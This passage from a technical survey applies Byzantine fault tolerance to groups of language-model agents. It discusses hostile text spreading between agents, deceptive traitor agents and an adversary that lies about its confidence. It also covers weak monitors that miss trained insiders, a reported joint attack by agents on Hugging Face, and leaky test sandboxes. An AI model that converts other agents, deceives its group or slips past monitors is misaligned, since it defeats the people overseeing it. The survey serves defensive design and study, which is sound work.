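A formula that Bonomi and colleagues use for a class of approximate-agreement protocols helps explain the differences. A group needs more than 3a + 2s + b agents if a of them may equivocate, s may send everyone the same wrong message, and b are visibly faulty, for example because they are silent. When f faults move between rounds, up to f cured agents are present as well as the f faulty ones. Each cured agent adds 1 to the requirement if it is silent, 2 if it sends everyone the same wrong message, and 3 if it equivocates, which gives the limits 4f, 5f and 6f. In the model of Buhrman and colleagues, a fault leaves its host after the host has sent its messages but before it receives any, so the cured agent can use a full round of messages before it sends again.

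Agreement is also harder to keep than in the classical setting, because a cured agent may have lost the decision and must recover it from the others. Pan and Potop-Butucaru's *Mobile Byzantine Agreement in a Trusted World* therefore requires agents to decide again at the end of every round, and assumes that at least one agent stays uncorrupted for a number of rounds proportional to n. It also proves that trusted counters, which prevent equivocation, reduce the minimum number of agents to 3f + 1 in Garay's model and to 2f + 1 in Buhrman and colleagues' model.

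These models capture several features of contagion among language-model agents. Any agent may become faulty, and a faulty agent may recover but still be misled by its saved notes. The model of Buhrman and colleagues also lets faults travel with messages, as a virus would.

But in all four models, faults move between agents without increasing in number. A converted language-model agent can convert others and remain converted, so no fixed f limits the total. Ostrovsky and Yung avoid this problem by assuming that detection and recovery keep pace with infection, and they call the alternative "a hopeless case". In the ten-agent example, the first message converts 0.9 readers on average, so the group would have to find and reset about one agent per round from the start.

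The models also assume that a cured agent can reload its program from memory that no fault can alter. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied agents that could edit their own instruction files, and the texts spread best from those files. Making the files read-only would bring such agents closer to the models, although hostile text could still convert them within a session. The attacker in these models can also choose which agents to corrupt, whatever the messages contain. The models therefore don't account for a warning that makes a reader harder to convert, or for a text that works on one language model and fails on another.

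### What authentication still provides

Authentication still prevents a traitor from writing in another agent's name. If agents sign their messages, an agent that receives a hostile instruction can also show the others who sent it, and the group can exclude the sender. If a group of ten with three faulty agents excludes one of them, nine agents remain, and tolerating the other two faults requires only seven.

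Unlike two contradictory signed votes, a misleading paragraph does not prove that its author is faulty. Ju and colleagues had a language model read the debates and name the insider. It found their trained insider in only 13.0% of debates, and it accused some agent in 20.5% of debates with no insider. A group that relied on this monitor would often expel honest agents and usually keep the traitor.

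A signature also identifies only the agent that sent a message, which may not be where its content originated. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, agents often restated a text in their own words before passing it on. A converted agent signs the restated message with its own valid key, so the signature identifies a victim of the attack. The group can exclude or reset that agent, but the original traitor may remain.

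Protocols for connecting language-model agents have the same limits. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another. Over the web, both rely on ordinary security measures such as encrypted connections and access tokens. A token identifies the sender of a request only to the receiver, so it provides an authenticated channel rather than a signature. The 3f + 1 bound therefore applies. A valid token also doesn't show that the text is safe for a model to read.

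Authentication also covers only the channels the designers know about. Wu and colleagues examined publicly available systems for testing agents and found that two supposedly separate test environments could exchange data over a shared default network. Disconnecting the receiving environment from the network stopped this. Without such isolation, an agent the group has excluded may still be able to reach the others.

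### Fixed message formats

Ostrovsky and Yung argued that the extra messages in their protocol would not help a virus to spread, because these messages have a special form and are "guaranteed to be virus-free". Language-model agents could use the same defence with the one-bit messages of the phase-king algorithm. An ordinary program can send the bits, count them and discard anything else, while the language model only supplies the agent's initial vote. No message from another agent reaches the model, so none can convert it, and the classical assumption holds again.

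The vote format has to be strict, because a free-text field for reasons can carry an instruction to any model that reads it. Even a strict format does not protect against hostile text from other sources, such as a web page that several agents read before they vote.

Agents that have to judge a free-text proposal must read it unless a program can test it. A designer can still limit the model to reading the proposal and returning "yes" or "no", while an ordinary program runs the protocol. A hostile proposal can then change an agent's vote, but it cannot make the agent equivocate, miscount or forward the text. If the proposal sways four of the ten agents, they count as honest agents with bad inputs, and the group still reaches agreement.

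It may still agree on the wrong answer. In the ten-agent example, suppose every reader votes "no" unless the traitor's proposal sways it. If the traitor and the swayed readers total three or fewer, the protocol guarantees the result "no", because it would do so even if all of them were Byzantine. With four or more "yes" votes, the protocol no longer guarantees that result. The 5.3% risk therefore remains, but it now affects whether the decision is right rather than whether the agents agree. The risk does not grow from round to round, because the votes carry no text.

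Limiting agents to fixed votes prevents them from exchanging evidence or suggesting a better option. An agent that notices a mistake in a proposal can vote against it but cannot tell the others what the mistake is. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the rise from 37.9% to 92.8% depended entirely on the final model reading what the others had written, but this also let one deceptive model undo most of the gain.

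## Honest agents that make the same mistake

A hostile proposal can lead several honest agents to cast the same wrong vote, but this can also happen without an attacker. Seven copies of one model may all misread the same policy, or seven different models may all rely on the same outdated database. In either case, the agents follow the protocol correctly and agree on a wrong answer.

### Where independence matters

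The 3f + 1 theorems require only that at most f agents are faulty. The faulty agents may coordinate, so the theorems do not assume that agents fail independently. Researchers working on language-model agents sometimes get this wrong. He and Yu (2026) wrote in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* that classical Byzantine fault tolerance "assumes independent node failures". Their next paper on the subject, *The Honest Quorum Problem*, correctly states that it does not.

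Designers rely on independence when they argue that more than f faults are unlikely. Suppose each agent is faulty with probability 1%, independently of the others. The third column of the table gives the probability that more than f of the 3f + 1 agents are faulty. For the last column, suppose that all agents run the same software and that, with probability 0.1%, a bug makes all of them faulty at once. Each agent's total risk is still 1%, but a tenth of it now comes from the shared bug.

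| n | f | More than f faulty, independent faults | More than f faulty, with the shared bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.059% | 0.148% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.0034% | 0.102% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.00020% | 0.100% |
| 13 | 4 | 0.000012% | 0.100% |

Going from four agents to thirteen makes the risk almost 5,000 times smaller if faults are independent, but the shared bug keeps the risk at 0.1% or higher however large the group is.

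In August 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR reported on the agents' joint attack on Hugging Face. The attack suggests that copies of a model can deviate together, although these agents could also influence one another through messages.

### Epistemic faults

He and Yu call a wrong judgment by an agent that follows the protocol an *epistemic fault*. They consider a group that reviews proposed changes to a computer system. Each agent receives the same proposal and evidence and signs a vote to approve, reject or abstain. The group makes the change if it has a certificate of at least q approvals. In their opening example, the proposal would give a service account write access where it had only read access. Every reviewer votes once, on time and with a valid signature, and enough of them approve the change, but it breaks a rule that isolates one part of the system from another.

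He and Yu call epistemic faults coherent when they coincide and dispersive when they scatter. When faults are coherent, many agents may approve the same harmful change, and the group may adopt it. When they are dispersive, no harmful change gets enough support, but a good one may not either.

Agreement does not imply a correct decision. Suppose no agent is Byzantine, and q honest agents all mistakenly approve a harmful change. Their votes form a valid certificate, so a consensus protocol that accepts such certificates can decide on the change. All agents then make the same decision, so the protocol satisfies agreement and termination.

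A stricter way of counting votes cannot fix this. Any rule that depends only on who signed which votes must accept some record of votes, because otherwise the group could never approve anything. But the same record could arise when the change is safe or when it is harmful and all the voters misjudged it, so the rule approves the change in both cases. This applies even to a rule that requires every agent to approve.

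The proof allows honest agents to make any errors, including the same error every time. It shows that votes guarantee a correct decision only if something limits how many honest agents can make the same mistake, or if the group has another source of evidence, such as a trusted program that checks the change. Votes may still carry information when neither condition holds.

He and Yu also show that a common cause sets a minimum level of risk. Suppose a group needs five approvals and contains five copies of a model that, in 1% of cases, all approve the same harmful change. The group's risk of approving a harmful change is then at least 1%, and adding more copies does not reduce it as long as the copies can still reach the threshold by themselves.

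### How many approvals to require

To choose the threshold q, a designer needs two numbers besides n and f. Let e be the largest number of honest agents that will mistakenly approve any one harmful change. Let u be the largest number of honest agents that will fail to provide a usable approval for a good change, because they reject it, abstain, answer too late or classify it differently from the others. The threshold must then meet three conditions:

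- **q > f + e.** A harmful change gets at most f approvals from Byzantine agents and e from honest ones, so it cannot reach the threshold.
- **2q − n > f.** This is the usual requirement that any two sets of q voters overlap in more than f members, so that the group cannot approve two conflicting changes.
- **q ≤ n − f − u.** A good change gets at least n − f − u approvals, even if every Byzantine agent stays silent.

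These match the conditions He and Yu prove. The second doesn't contain e, because an honest agent with poor judgment still votes only once, so it cannot help certify two conflicting changes.

The third condition allows a threshold of at most n − f − u. Substituting this value into the other two conditions shows that a suitable q exists if and only if n is at least both 3f + 2u + 1 and 2f + e + u + 1. When e and u are both zero, the minimum n is the usual 3f + 1, and a group of exactly that size needs 2f + 1 approvals, as in PBFT.

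The table applies the conditions to seven agents, one of which may be Byzantine.

| Threshold q | Smallest overlap, 2q − 7 | False approvals tolerated, e | Unusable honest votes tolerated, u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 (too small) | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 5 | None, because one silent Byzantine agent blocks every change |

With a threshold of five, three honest agents can make the same mistake without harm, because the Byzantine agent's approval brings the total to only four. If a fourth honest agent makes the mistake, there are five approvals and the group adopts the harmful change. A threshold of six would prevent this, but one honest abstention and one silent Byzantine agent could then block a good change.

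A designer could instead count every mistaken agent as Byzantine. This is safe but wasteful, as He and Yu point out. With one Byzantine agent and three false approvals, this approach would require 3 × (1 + 3) + 1 = 13 agents, although seven are enough if at most one honest vote is unusable.

He and Yu illustrate their conditions with two imaginary groups of seven agents, each with at most one Byzantine agent. The first group is seven copies of one model, with e = 5 and u = 2. Stopping harmful changes would require a threshold of seven, but any threshold above four could block good ones, so no threshold works. The second group draws on three model families, with e = 2 and u = 1, and a threshold of five works. He and Yu chose these numbers as examples and did not measure them.

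Nobody knows e and u exactly. He and Yu propose estimating them by testing the group on cases with known answers and accepting a small probability that the true numbers are higher. The protocol still guarantees agreement, but ensures correct and timely decisions only with high probability. Detecting rare failures requires many tests. If no more than e agents wrongly approved the same harmful change in any of 500 independent test cases, the probability of exceeding e could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. The estimates stop being valid when a model, its instructions or its data sources change, and an attacker may pick cases that the tests did not cover.

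The designer has to measure how often a mistake is shared by enough agents to reach the threshold, because this can't be worked out from each agent's error rate and the correlation between each pair's errors. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time. In one group, either none or exactly two are wrong, and the four possible cases are equally likely. In another group, either exactly one or all three are wrong, again with four equally likely cases. The errors of any two agents are independent in both groups, yet the majority is wrong 75% of the time in the first group and 25% in the second.

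### One data source behind several votes

A small number of data sources can determine the votes of a large group. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) considers five reviewers who can authorise an action with three approvals. Three of them read the same stale monitoring data. Suppose the action is to delete a database replica that is still in use, but the stale data shows no active queries. All three may approve the deletion, which would then pass even if the other two read live data and reject it.

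One fault is enough to cause this error, despite the five votes. He and Yu define the *structural epistemic cut* as the smallest number of underlying faults that together affect enough reviewers to authorise an action. The cut is one in this example, and would be three if each reviewer had a separate source. It only counts the reviewers that a fault can reach, and one of them may still notice that the data is old and reject the deletion.

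Adding reviewers does not increase the cut if the threshold stays the same. Two additional reviewers with live data could both vote against the deletion, but the first three approvals would still authorise it. Raising the threshold from three to four among the original five would increase the cut to two, because a second fault would have to mislead another reviewer. But if one of the other two reviewers may be Byzantine, its approval is enough to reach four.

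The result depends on which faults the designer includes. Two reviewers may use different interfaces that read the same database. If the designer considers only the interfaces, the reviewers appear to have separate sources, and an action that requires both approvals has a cut of two. Including the database reduces the cut to one. Finding another shared cause can lower the cut but cannot raise it.

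*The Honest Quorum Problem* and *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* are both preprints from the authors' own project, OpenKedge. The second tests its mechanism only by mathematical derivation and simulation. In the simulation, three reviewers decide by majority whether to approve an unsafe action, and one data source is corrupt. When all three used the corrupt source, they approved the action in 97.3% of cases if they used the same model and 96.8% if they used different ones. When each had its own source, the rate was 6.7% whether or not they used the same model.

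These numbers follow from how He and Yu programmed the simulation. The reviewers were random processes with set probabilities of passing on an error, not language models, and the different "models" differed in little more than their labels. The simulation also left out faults that affect a whole model family. Three copies of one model with separate data sources therefore got a cut of two, but including such a fault would have reduced it to one. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks to test real models but have not yet reported any results.

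### How often models share errors

Engineers faced the same question long before language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs for the same task, and the system votes on their outputs, in the hope that different programmers will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in a 1986 experiment and, as He and Yu recount, showed that separately written versions can fail together. Common causes include errors in the specification that all teams receive and inputs that are difficult for everyone.

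Besides sharing a specification, language models often have overlapping training data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same option on questions both got wrong.

| Dataset | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
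|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The comparison with random choice somewhat overstates what the models have in common. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would pick the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts. However, the effect on a group's vote is the same whether the models share a wrong answer because of their training or because of the question.

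Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. A shared architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

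Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also report that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They used a different measure, because accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions. Their measure, CAPA, is

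(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. CAPA also takes into account how much probability each model assigns to each option, rather than only its final choice.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge answers from 39 models without access to the correct solutions. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right only 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. If agents approve one another's proposals, this bias can increase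 e, because an agent is more likely to accept a mistake that it would have made itself.

These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, but more recent work finds similar patterns. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Shared errors may not explain all of the vote's shortfall, since a majority vote also gives weaker models the same weight as the best one.

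*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) measured correlations between the errors of three models that determined the outcomes of prediction markets. The correlations ranged from 0.529 to 0.689, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones. Each model was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but the actual gain was smaller. The study suggests that the models often failed together because the evidence they retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

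A formula in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows how quickly correlation reduces the benefit of more voters. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the total from N voters varies as much, relative to its size, as the total from

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. With ρ = 0.6, three voters are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones and fifteen to about 1.6. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than 1.7. The formula describes the spread of the vote count, so it cannot replace a direct measurement of how often a harmful proposal gets q approvals.

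He and Yu cite two other 2026 studies with similar findings. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, in *Consensus is not verification*, found that polling models about what is true can fail to improve on a single answer and can amplify shared misconceptions. Turkmen and colleagues modelled correlated errors in groups of language models and found that the gains from majority voting level off earlier than they would if errors were independent.

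### What diversity reduces

A mixed group can still do better than copies of one model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) provides evidence of this for questions with a definite answer. One strong model wrote 12 candidate answers to each question, and the researchers compared methods for choosing among them. On all seven benchmarks, choosing by consensus among different models was more accurate than taking the first model's most frequent answer, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. But some errors remained because the models shared them.

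Voting works best on such questions when the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose four of ten agents find the right answer and the other six each make a different mistake. The right answer then has the most votes, even though most agents are wrong. Diversity can help by making the mistakes differ.

Limiting agents to approving or rejecting a fixed proposal protects them from hostile messages, but it also removes this advantage of diversity. Agents that wrongly approve a harmful change all support the same outcome, whatever their reasons. Diversity can still help if the agents make mistakes on different proposals.

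*Semantic Quorum Assurance* provides some evidence for such a gain. He and Yu tested a panel of agents on 500 scenarios involving changes to computer systems. After excluding ambiguous scenarios, they report that unsafe approvals fell from 18.5% with a single reviewer to 0.3% with the panel. But they were testing their own prototype, and the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from using different models, because the panel's members also had different roles and weighted votes, and some could veto a change.

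Suppose a group mixes model families, up to f agents may be Byzantine, and all members of one family may misjudge a case together, either by approving a harmful change or by rejecting a good one. If each family has at most s members, then e and u are both s, and the threshold conditions require at least 3f + 2s + 1 agents. With one Byzantine agent and two members per family, that means eight agents from four families, with a threshold of five. A harmful change gets at most three approvals, two from the mistaken family and one from the Byzantine agent, while a good change gets at least five.

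This works only if no two families make the same mistake on the same proposal. If two families wrongly approve a harmful change, their four votes and the Byzantine agent's make five, and the group adopts it. Measurements by Kim and colleagues suggest that such overlaps are common. On HuggingFace, even pairs of models with average accuracy, from different companies and with different architectures, chose the same wrong option on about 40% of the questions they both got wrong. The four families would also need separate data sources, because one outdated database could mislead all eight agents.

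## Experiments on agreement among language-model agents

The voting thresholds above assume that honest agents follow the protocol without error. An ordinary program is designed to do so, but a language model given the rules as text may misread them, miscount votes or reverse a decision. Researchers have therefore tested whether groups of models can reach agreement at all.

### Agreeing on a number

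In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of language models try to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Each honest agent starts with a random number and has no reason to prefer one result over another. In every round, each agent posts a number and a short justification, which a simulator delivers to all the others. The agents then read the new numbers and vote on whether to stop. The game ends when at least two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

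A game ends in *valid consensus* if it stops while all honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with that number. If it stops in any other state, the consensus is invalid. If it reaches the 50-round limit, there is no consensus.

Berdoz and colleagues first ran 600 games without traitors, using the small open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B in groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents. Only 41.6% of the games ended in valid consensus.

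| Games without traitors | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned that there may be traitors | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, not warned | 75.4% |

The warning also doubled the time the agents needed to converge, even though there were no traitors among them. Part of the difference may come from reassurance in the other version of the instructions, which tells the agents that everyone is honest and that they should trust one another, although Berdoz and colleagues describe it as leaving out any mention of traitors.

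An ordinary program could win all of these games in one round by having every agent post its starting number and then adopt the smallest number on the list. The language models were instead instructed to look at what most agents were proposing and choose a number that would help the group agree. But the starting numbers were mostly different, so at first there was no majority to join, and each agent had to guess which numbers the others would choose next.

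### Why most failures were timeouts

In the next set of games, Berdoz and colleagues combined eight honest Qwen3-14B agents with one to four traitors. They report that valid consensus collapsed with even a single traitor. The groups usually ran out of time and rarely settled on a wrong result.

The stopping rule explains much of this. The table shows how many votes end the game, and how many of the eight honest agents must vote to stop if none of the traitors do or if all of them do.

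| Traitors | All agents | Votes needed to stop | Honest votes needed if no traitor votes to stop | Honest votes needed if all traitors do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

Traitors cannot end a game early unless at least four or five honest agents wrongly vote to stop. But when there are three or four traitors, one hesitant honest agent is enough to keep the game going. The researchers also told the traitors that they would win if the deadline passed without agreement, and that voting to continue was usually their best choice.

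Honest agents had good reason to hesitate before voting to stop. They were supposed to stop once all honest agents proposed the same number, but they did not know who was honest. A traitor who keeps proposing a different number looks just like an honest agent who has not yet switched to the common one. The instructions were also inconsistent. One rule required all agents to propose the same number before stopping, while another required this only of the honest ones. An agent that followed the first rule would never vote to stop while a traitor kept proposing a different number.

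The high share of timeouts therefore depends partly on how the game was set up. More games might have ended in a wrong decision if the stopping rule had been easier to meet or if the traitors had tried to promote a particular number. Berdoz and colleagues note that they tested only one traitor strategy.

### How the game differs from the theorem

The traitors in this game cannot equivocate, because the simulator delivers each message to everyone. The ring proof of the 3f + 1 bound needs a faulty agent that tells its two neighbours different things, so it does not apply here. As with a shared transcript, 2f + 1 agents are enough for consensus under the unanimity rule. All the groups had at least that many, including the one with four traitors among 12 agents, which would need 13 agents if traitors could equivocate.

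In another respect the game is harder than ordinary consensus, because the result must be a number that an honest agent started with. This condition, called strong validity, requires at least 52 agents when there are 51 possible numbers and one traitor. The group with one traitor had only nine agents, so no algorithm could have guaranteed valid consensus.

An algorithm could still succeed most of the time. After all nine agents had posted their numbers, they could use a shared random draw to pick one of the numbers for everyone to adopt. The probability that it came from an honest agent would be at least 8/9, or about 89%. With four traitors among 12 agents, the probability would be at least 67%. No other method has a higher probability of success in the worst case.

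However, the domain-size bound does not explain the failures that Berdoz and colleagues observed. It predicts that a group may agree on a traitor's number, but most of the unsuccessful groups reached no agreement.

### A test with a frontier model

Qwen3-14B is a small model, and larger ones may do better. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in a different game, which has no traitors but gives the agents conflicting interests. Thirty-six agents have 50 rounds to all choose the same colour, red or blue, and nobody earns anything unless they do. Half of them earn more if the group chooses red (£0.20 instead of £0.15), and the other half earn more if it chooses blue. Each agent sees only the colours of its neighbours in a network.

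GPT-5.6 Sol agents reached unanimity in 129 of 180 games (72%). Six open models, all released in 2024, did so in 165 of 2,160 games (7.6%). The two figures are not directly comparable, because GPT-5.6 Sol played under only six of the twelve sets of conditions used for the open models. Size alone does not explain the gap. When agents could message the whole network, one of the smallest models, Qwen 2.5 3B, agreed at least as often as people do in similar experiments.

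According to Jones and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol was less stubborn than the open models. It followed the majority of its neighbours more consistently, and its messages contained more information about what those neighbours were doing.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all 30 games in which the agents could not send messages and the network consisted of nine tightly connected groups of four, each linked to the next by a single connection. An agent that follows the majority of its neighbours in this network mostly follows its own group, so adjacent groups can settle on different colours and stay that way. In the other five conditions, the model succeeded in 86% of games.

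A rule fixed in advance would have solved even the hardest case. If all 36 agents had been programmed to choose red, they would have agreed in the first round without any messages, though half would have earned less than they could have.

### Discarding extreme values

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether a piece of classical code could help language models agree despite traitors. They used a simpler version of the number game, with 15 honest agents based on the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The game lasts a fixed number of rounds, with no vote on when to stop, and each agent sees only the numbers from the previous round. The group succeeds if all honest agents hold the same number at the end, even if no one started with it.

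With 15 honest agents, the condition n ≥ 3f + 1 holds for up to seven traitors. Yet the groups often failed with far fewer. Anand and Pappas then added a filter between the incoming numbers and the language model. If there are B traitors, the filter works as follows:

1. It sorts the numbers that the agent has received.
2. It removes the B smallest and the B largest.
3. It shows the remaining numbers to the model, which proposes its next number.

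Suppose two of seven agents are traitors. The honest agents post 12, 18, 20, 25 and 31, and the traitors post 1 and 49. The filter removes 1, 12, 31 and 49, so the model receives only 18, 20 and 25.

The filter also works if the traitors' numbers are not the most extreme ones. Any number that survives has at least B numbers below it in the sorted list, all smaller or equal. Traitors posted at most B numbers, so an honest agent must have posted either the surviving number or one of those below it. By the same argument, an honest agent posted either the surviving number or one of those above it. Every number shown to the model therefore lies within the range of the honest agents' numbers. The classical algorithms that use this filter then compute the agent's next number with a fixed formula, but Anand and Pappas left this step to the model.

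The filter raised the success rate to nearly 100%. The next table shows results from one set of tests, with ten games per cell. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

| Temperature | No traitors | Two traitors | Two traitors, with filter | Four traitors | Four traitors, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
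| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Ten games are too few to estimate rates precisely. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. But the filter's advantage is large and appears at every temperature. Without the filter, groups with six or nine traitors almost never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

Part of the filter's benefit is unrelated to traitors. In another test with no traitors, the filter removed six numbers from each end, and the success rate rose from 60% to 100%. Removing 12 of 15 numbers leaves the models at most three different numbers to choose from, so they can more easily settle on the same one.

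The test was also easy for the filter. Anand and Pappas told some traitors to post numbers near 50 and others to post low numbers, but did not tell any of them about the filter. The traitors therefore posted the kind of numbers that the filter removes. A traitor who knew about the filter could post numbers within the range of the honest agents' numbers, which the filter would not remove.

The filter kept working with eight or more traitors, which is more than n ≥ 3f + 1 allows. Anand and Pappas explain that the theorem implies only that some attack can succeed in such groups, not that every attack does. In addition, each traitor in their game broadcasts a single number to all its neighbours, so the 3f + 1 limit does not apply to the fully connected groups.

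Another experiment used a network with some links missing, for which classical theory guarantees success with up to four traitors if the agents use the filter and a suitable formula. The models already agreed in most of these games without the filter, so adding the filter made little difference.

### Voting weighted by confidence

Other researchers have reported success with far more faulty agents than the classical theory allows. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, tested groups in which six of the seven agents were faulty, a rate of 85.7%. Their method, CP-WBFT, gives more weight to agents that are more confident:

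1. Each agent answers a question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1. In one version, the agent states its own confidence. In the other, a small classifier called a *probe* estimates from the model's internal activations whether the answer is correct.
2. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's confidence is higher than its own.
3. The system selects the answer with the highest average confidence, and breaks ties by the number of supporters.

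When every agent was linked to every other, the probe version answered every question correctly in both main tests, one on school mathematics and one on whether a request is safe to answer. The version using self-stated confidence answered 90% of the mathematics questions correctly, but only 30% of the safety questions.

The "Byzantine" agents in these tests were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo in a group with GPT-4o mini. They answered the questions as well as they could and did not deliberately mislead the other agents. Each test had only ten questions, which the researchers chose because the stronger model tended to get them right and the weaker one did not.

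In the mathematics test with self-stated confidence, the agents gave the correct answer 70% of the time before exchanging any messages. That is about five out of seven agents, so on average almost four of the six "faulty" agents, which used weaker models, were already right.

In the probe version, all six weaker models did start with wrong answers, and the system still found the right one. This is good evidence that the probe can recognise correct answers from these models. But the probe needs each model's real activations, and an agent controlled by an attacker could send false activations or a false score.

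A group with six faulty agents out of seven has only one honest member. That agent cannot violate agreement, because there is no other honest agent to disagree with, and it can satisfy the unanimity rule by keeping its own answer. The same is true of a larger test by Zheng and colleagues with 14 faulty agents out of 15. The experiments measure how well a system picks out a correct answer, which is useful but is a different problem from Byzantine agreement.

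Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested CP-WBFT with an agent that lies about its confidence. Their groups had four strong models, two weaker ones and one adversary that always claimed a confidence of 1.0. On 30 commonsense questions, with GPT-5 as the strong model and GPT-4o as the weaker one, the average accuracy of agents on a fully connected network fell from 69.0% before they communicated to 14.3% afterwards. On 100 mathematics problems with older models, it fell from 52.7% to 42.3%. Agents using CP-WBFT copy whichever agent reports the highest confidence, so one liar among seven could do this much damage, whereas classical protocols for seven agents tolerate two faulty ones.

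Lee and colleagues proposed that the receiver of an answer should score it instead. In their method, each agent uses its own model to rate the answers it receives, discards a limited number of those it rates below its own, and revises its answer based on the rest. Average accuracy on the commonsense questions stayed at 69.5%, and the group's final answer was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for CP-WBFT.

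Under this method, a sender can no longer choose its own score, but it can still write a convincing wrong answer. Lee and colleagues prove that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The agent's own model assigns those scores, so the guarantee is only as good as that model's judgment. The model also has to read a hostile message to score it.

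### Scoring panels and weighted votes

*DecentLLMs*, a system described in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), leaves less of the procedure to the models. Worker models answer a question independently, and evaluator models score each answer on five criteria. Ordinary code then broadcasts the scores in a way that prevents equivocation, combines them, and selects the answer with the best overall score.

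To combine the scores, the code treats each evaluator's five scores for an answer as a point in five dimensions. It then computes the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' points. A minority of extreme scores has limited influence on it. In one example, eight honest evaluators gave an answer between 66 and 100 points out of 100, and a faulty one gave it zero. The answer's combined score was 88.2, whereas a simple average would have been 78.9.

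Jo and Park simulated faulty workers by inserting advertisements into their answers and changing numbers at random. The simulated faulty evaluators always gave faulty workers 100 points and honest workers zero. For one question, Jo and Park added faulty evaluators to the eight honest ones. The system chose a correct answer with up to six faulty evaluators (43% of the panel), but chose a faulty worker's answer with seven.

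In the same example, the honest evaluators made serious mistakes, giving a wrong answer 83.0 points and a correct one 55.6. The code combined the scores properly, but it could not correct the evaluators' errors.

In *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), Luo, Sun and colleagues proposed a scheme in which a leader presents its answer and the other models compare it with their own. The group accepts the leader's answer if models with more than two-thirds of the total voting weight judge it at least as good as their own. A model's weight depends on the quality of its past answers and on how trustworthy it appears.

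Luo and colleagues tested security with a numerical simulation that contains no language models. Each simulated voter approves the leader's answer with a set probability, and the trust weights come from a normal distribution. "Security" here means the chance that the answer gets enough votes, so approving a bad answer would also count as a success. They tested real models separately. Fifteen volunteers rated the system's answers 20.5% higher on average than a single model's, but this measures quality rather than resistance to attack. In another test, four models proposed ways for self-driving cars to avoid accidents, and Luo and colleagues describe no faulty model among them.

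The scheme's proofs assume 3f + 1 agents with equally weighted votes. If the weights differ, a faulty minority of agents could hold more than a third of the total weight. The leader also assigns the weights, so a faulty leader could give more weight to other faulty agents.

| Study | How the researchers simulated faults | Could faulty agents equivocate or adapt in the test? | Was there a correct answer? | What the system has to trust |
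|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Weaker models, on questions they tend to get wrong | No | Yes | The confidence scores and the program that combines them |
| Jo and Park | Inserted advertisements, altered numbers and fixed scores of 100 or 0 | No, although the design includes protection against equivocation | Yes | A majority of the evaluators, their judgment and a known limit on message delays |
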